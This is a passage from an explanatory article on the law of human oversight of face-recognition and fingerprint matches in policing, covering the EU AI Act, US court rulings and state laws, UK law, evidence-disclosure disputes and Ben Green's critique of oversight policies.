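Courts could read "solely" more broadly. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* that a German agency's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision under data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a decision might still count as automated if the examiner accepted nearly every rank 1 candidate. But *SCHUFA* concerned a different law, and examiners usually reject most of the candidates they see.

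### When the EU rules start

Most of the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The new date for the listed systems, including biometrics, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

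Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that buys face-search software before the rules start could therefore use it for some time before Article 14 applies.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited most live face recognition by police in public places and the building of face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. A separate EU directive on police data already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

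### The Kentucky ruling on an uncorroborated match

American law on this question comes mainly from state statutes and the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky applied the amendment to a face match in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio.

Police arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank when somebody presented it. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence city detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. His complaint accuses Kilmer of relying solely on face recognition, although under department policy a match is only an investigative lead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

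Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody committed a crime. He also refused, for now, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

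The judge was ruling on an early request to dismiss the suit, so he or she had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true and decide whether they would add up to a legal wrong. Osorio still has to prove what Kilmer did, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. Other courts do not have to follow a single trial judge's ruling, though they may find it persuasive.

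The word "uncorroborated" also limits the ruling's reach. If a witness picked the suspect from a line-up after the search, police can say they had corroboration. In a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff's unsuccessful suit against Detroit police, the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, argued that a witness identification based solely on a face-search result is "inherently suggestive".

Another part of Meredith's reasoning could help more people. He saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he concluded that Osorio was the culprit. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a defendant can challenge a warrant if the officer who applied for it deliberately or recklessly made false statements. Courts have extended this to omissions, asking whether the application would still show probable cause with the missing facts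 added. In a case like Woodruff's, those facts would include how the suspect came to be in the line-up.

A Cleveland murder case, *State v. Tolbert*, involved a similar dispute over a search warrant. In February 2024, police sent video from a convenience store to a state intelligence group, which ran a face search with software from Clearview AI. The ACLU of Ohio accuses police of hiding their reliance on that search when they applied for the warrant. A trial judge suppressed the resulting evidence, and prosecutors appealed. In a brief, the NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, defended the suppression, arguing that the detective had made false statements intentionally or recklessly.

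Police can lose a case by disclosing that they used software. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that an Arizona judge released a drink-driving suspect in November 2026 after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to help write the report. The judge found no probable cause. The case did not involve a face search, but it shows why an officer might prefer not to mention software in an application, and why a duty to disclose it needs penalties for officers who don't comply.

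### Evidence before the line-up

Williams's lawsuit led to stricter rules in Detroit. In a June 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face-search result or a line-up that directly followed one. Before putting a face-search candidate in a line-up, police must have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

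Indiana's 2026 rule works in a similar way, requiring police to have other evidence before they put a face-search candidate in a line-up.

Rules like these stop the line-up from being the first test of the software's lead. Suppose again that a candidate has a 30% chance of being the culprit after an examiner's review, and that a witness's choice has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, the figure for the largest gallery in Argueta and colleagues' experiment. If the witness chose the candidate, that alone would raise the chance to 54%. If police first found phone records with a likelihood ratio of 20, the chance would be 90% before the line-up and 96% after the witness's choice. If the records placed the candidate in another city, there would usually be no line-up.

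A weak definition of "other evidence" would undo much of this benefit, for example by letting police count an old arrest. Detroit's wording, "independent and reliable", addresses this problem better than a requirement for any evidence besides the match.

Other states regulate different stages of the process. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) sorts their restrictions into types, including probable-cause requirements and limits to serious or violent crimes. Under Maine's 2021 law, police generally need probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the image committed a serious crime, and the search result alone cannot establish probable cause for an arrest. Washington's 2020 law also prevents a match from being the sole basis for probable cause, and it requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used face recognition. Maryland's 2024 law limits searches to listed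 crimes and requires independently obtained evidence to support a match.

Virginia's 2022 law bars police from including a match in the sworn statement they use to show probable cause, though a defendant can use a match as evidence of innocence. This stops a judge from giving the match too much weight. But if a line-up followed the search, the judge may also lack the "full picture" that Meredith wanted in Osorio's case. Police could disclose the search as background in their application and still have to establish probable cause from other evidence, though Virginia's wording may leave little room for that.

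A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows agencies to use only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and that meet a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but it leaves the percentage blank. An agency could fill in a figure based on clear portraits and then search with blurred video. The policy also requires agencies to record every search in line with the rules on evidence that could help the defence.

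### The position in the UK

When the Home Office opened a consultation on face recognition in December 2025, the UK had no statute specifically for police face searches. Forces in England and Wales relied on their general common-law powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. The consultation asked about a dedicated legal framework and closed in February 2026.

In data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". People subject to significant automated decisions get safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Approving every match without looking should not count as "meaningful" involvement, but the term does not specify an error rate or a minimum time for the comparison.

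In the leading court case, Ed Bridges, a campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition cameras, which compared passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It pointed out that officers checked every match before acting on it, but the court did not consider this enough. The judges noted that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying others, and English courts have long warned juries about this. *Bridges* is a rare case in which judges refused to accept human review as a substitute for testing the software.

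### The examiner in the witness box

Courts usually hear the examiner's testimony without hearing about the software search. Prosecutors rarely offer a face match or a candidate list as proof of identity. In the window-frame burglary, the examiner would testify that the mark and the suspect's print came from the same finger, and the judge would decide whether that opinion was reliable enough for a jury to hear.

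In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. Some states use an older test, under which the relevant scientific community must generally accept the method. In England and Wales, judges can consider the quality of an expert's data and whether the opinion properly accounts for uncertainty.

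An opinion can pass all of these tests even if software shaped it. A fingerprint examiner can describe a valid method and its overall error rate, even though the suspect came from a database search that selects close non-matches. A more useful error rate would come from testing examiners on candidates from a similar search, with the ranks and scores shown if the examiner in the case saw them. Lawyers can ask about this only if they know the search took place.

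The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would not close this gap. It would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, such as a similarity score that a prosecutor presents directly to a jury. Rule 702 already applies when an examiner testifies. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable for federal rules, it could not take effect before December 2027.

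### Should the defence see the other candidates?

The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant if it could affect the outcome. Courts have differed over whether this includes the rest of a candidate list.

In Florida, police photographed a man who had sold $50 of crack cocaine to undercover officers, and a face search led them to Willie Lynch. Lynch never received the photographs of the other candidates. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018. It reasoned that he could not show that the photographs would have helped his defence because he could not show that the other people resembled him, which would have been hard to do without seeing the photographs.

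In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), by contrast, New Jersey's appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence extensive information about a face search, including the software's error rates, any edits to the image, and the other candidates with their ranks and scores. The search had produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match for a robber, and two witnesses then picked him from photographs.

The *Arteaga* approach is better for finding mistakes. In the burglary, the defence would learn from the list that the suspect ranked third with a score of 1,905, and that the person at rank 1 scored 2,410. A defence expert could then compare the mark with the first two prints and check the examiner's decision to exclude them. The examiner may have been right, since a score is a poor guide to ridge detail. But disclosure exposes innocent people's photographs and prints, so courts may need to limit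 who sees them.

Disputes over DNA mixture software are often about access to the source code. A New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to TrueAllele's code in 2021. New York's highest court ruled in 2022 that the trial judge had properly admitted TrueAllele evidence even though the defendant never received the code. For a database search, the candidate list and the settings may be more useful than the code, because an examiner can read the list and repeat the search.

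None of these disclosure rules helps if the police report leaves the software out. Criminal Legal News describes how a report could state only that officers identified a vehicle after reviewing footage and investigating further, when software had made the connection. The defence would then see the evidence that police collected later, with no reason to question what led police to it.

### Do oversight rules expect too much of people?

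In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies from various governments. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some let officials override it, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people to spot and correct the software's mistakes, but Green pointed to experiments suggesting that people often couldn't.

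Green also thought the rules could do harm. Because a person would be checking the software, an agency might adopt a program it would otherwise consider too unreliable. When something went wrong, the agency and the vendor could blame that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called somebody in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

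The error rates of the passport officers and untrained reviewers described earlier support part of this objection. But even the untrained reviewers caught most of the false matches at the strictest level, so human checking can be useful, although it is much less reliable than the rules seem to assume.

Green proposed making agencies justify human oversight before they rely on it. An agency would have to show that the software suited the decision and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight worked. The public would have a chance to review the plan before the agency could adopt it.

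Defenders of human decision-making can reply that its purpose is not only to catch errors. A named examiner or detective has to give reasons, which a judge can examine and a defence lawyer can challenge. *Plausible Cause*, a law review article, argues that probable cause requires police to account for their decisions rather than meet a numerical standard. On that view, even a very accurate match would not be enough, because an officer who could only repeat the software's answer could not explain why the facts pointed to the suspect.

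Osorio's suit shows the practical value of requiring a human decision. He could sue a detective, and the judge could ask what that detective knew and had left out of the warrant application. If a program had issued the warrant automatically, Osorio might have had to show that a vendor or a city was at fault while knowing far less about how the decision was made.

This reply is stronger on remedies than on prevention. Osorio could sue only after spending time in jail, and the suit may still fail. Blaming an individual is also fair only if that person had a realistic chance of catching the mistake. Kilmer could have checked where Osorio was when somebody presented the cheque. An examiner with two nearly identical fingerprints and no other information may not have had that chance, and suing or dismissing that examiner would do little to protect the next suspect.

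An agency can meet Green's demand and still keep a named decision-maker by testing its examiners on the mistakes its own software makes. The AI Act requires part of what Green demands. Before first using most of the listed high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the risks to fundamental rights and describe the planned human oversight. A police force could meet that duty by accurately describing its review procedure, without measuring how many false matches its examiners accept.
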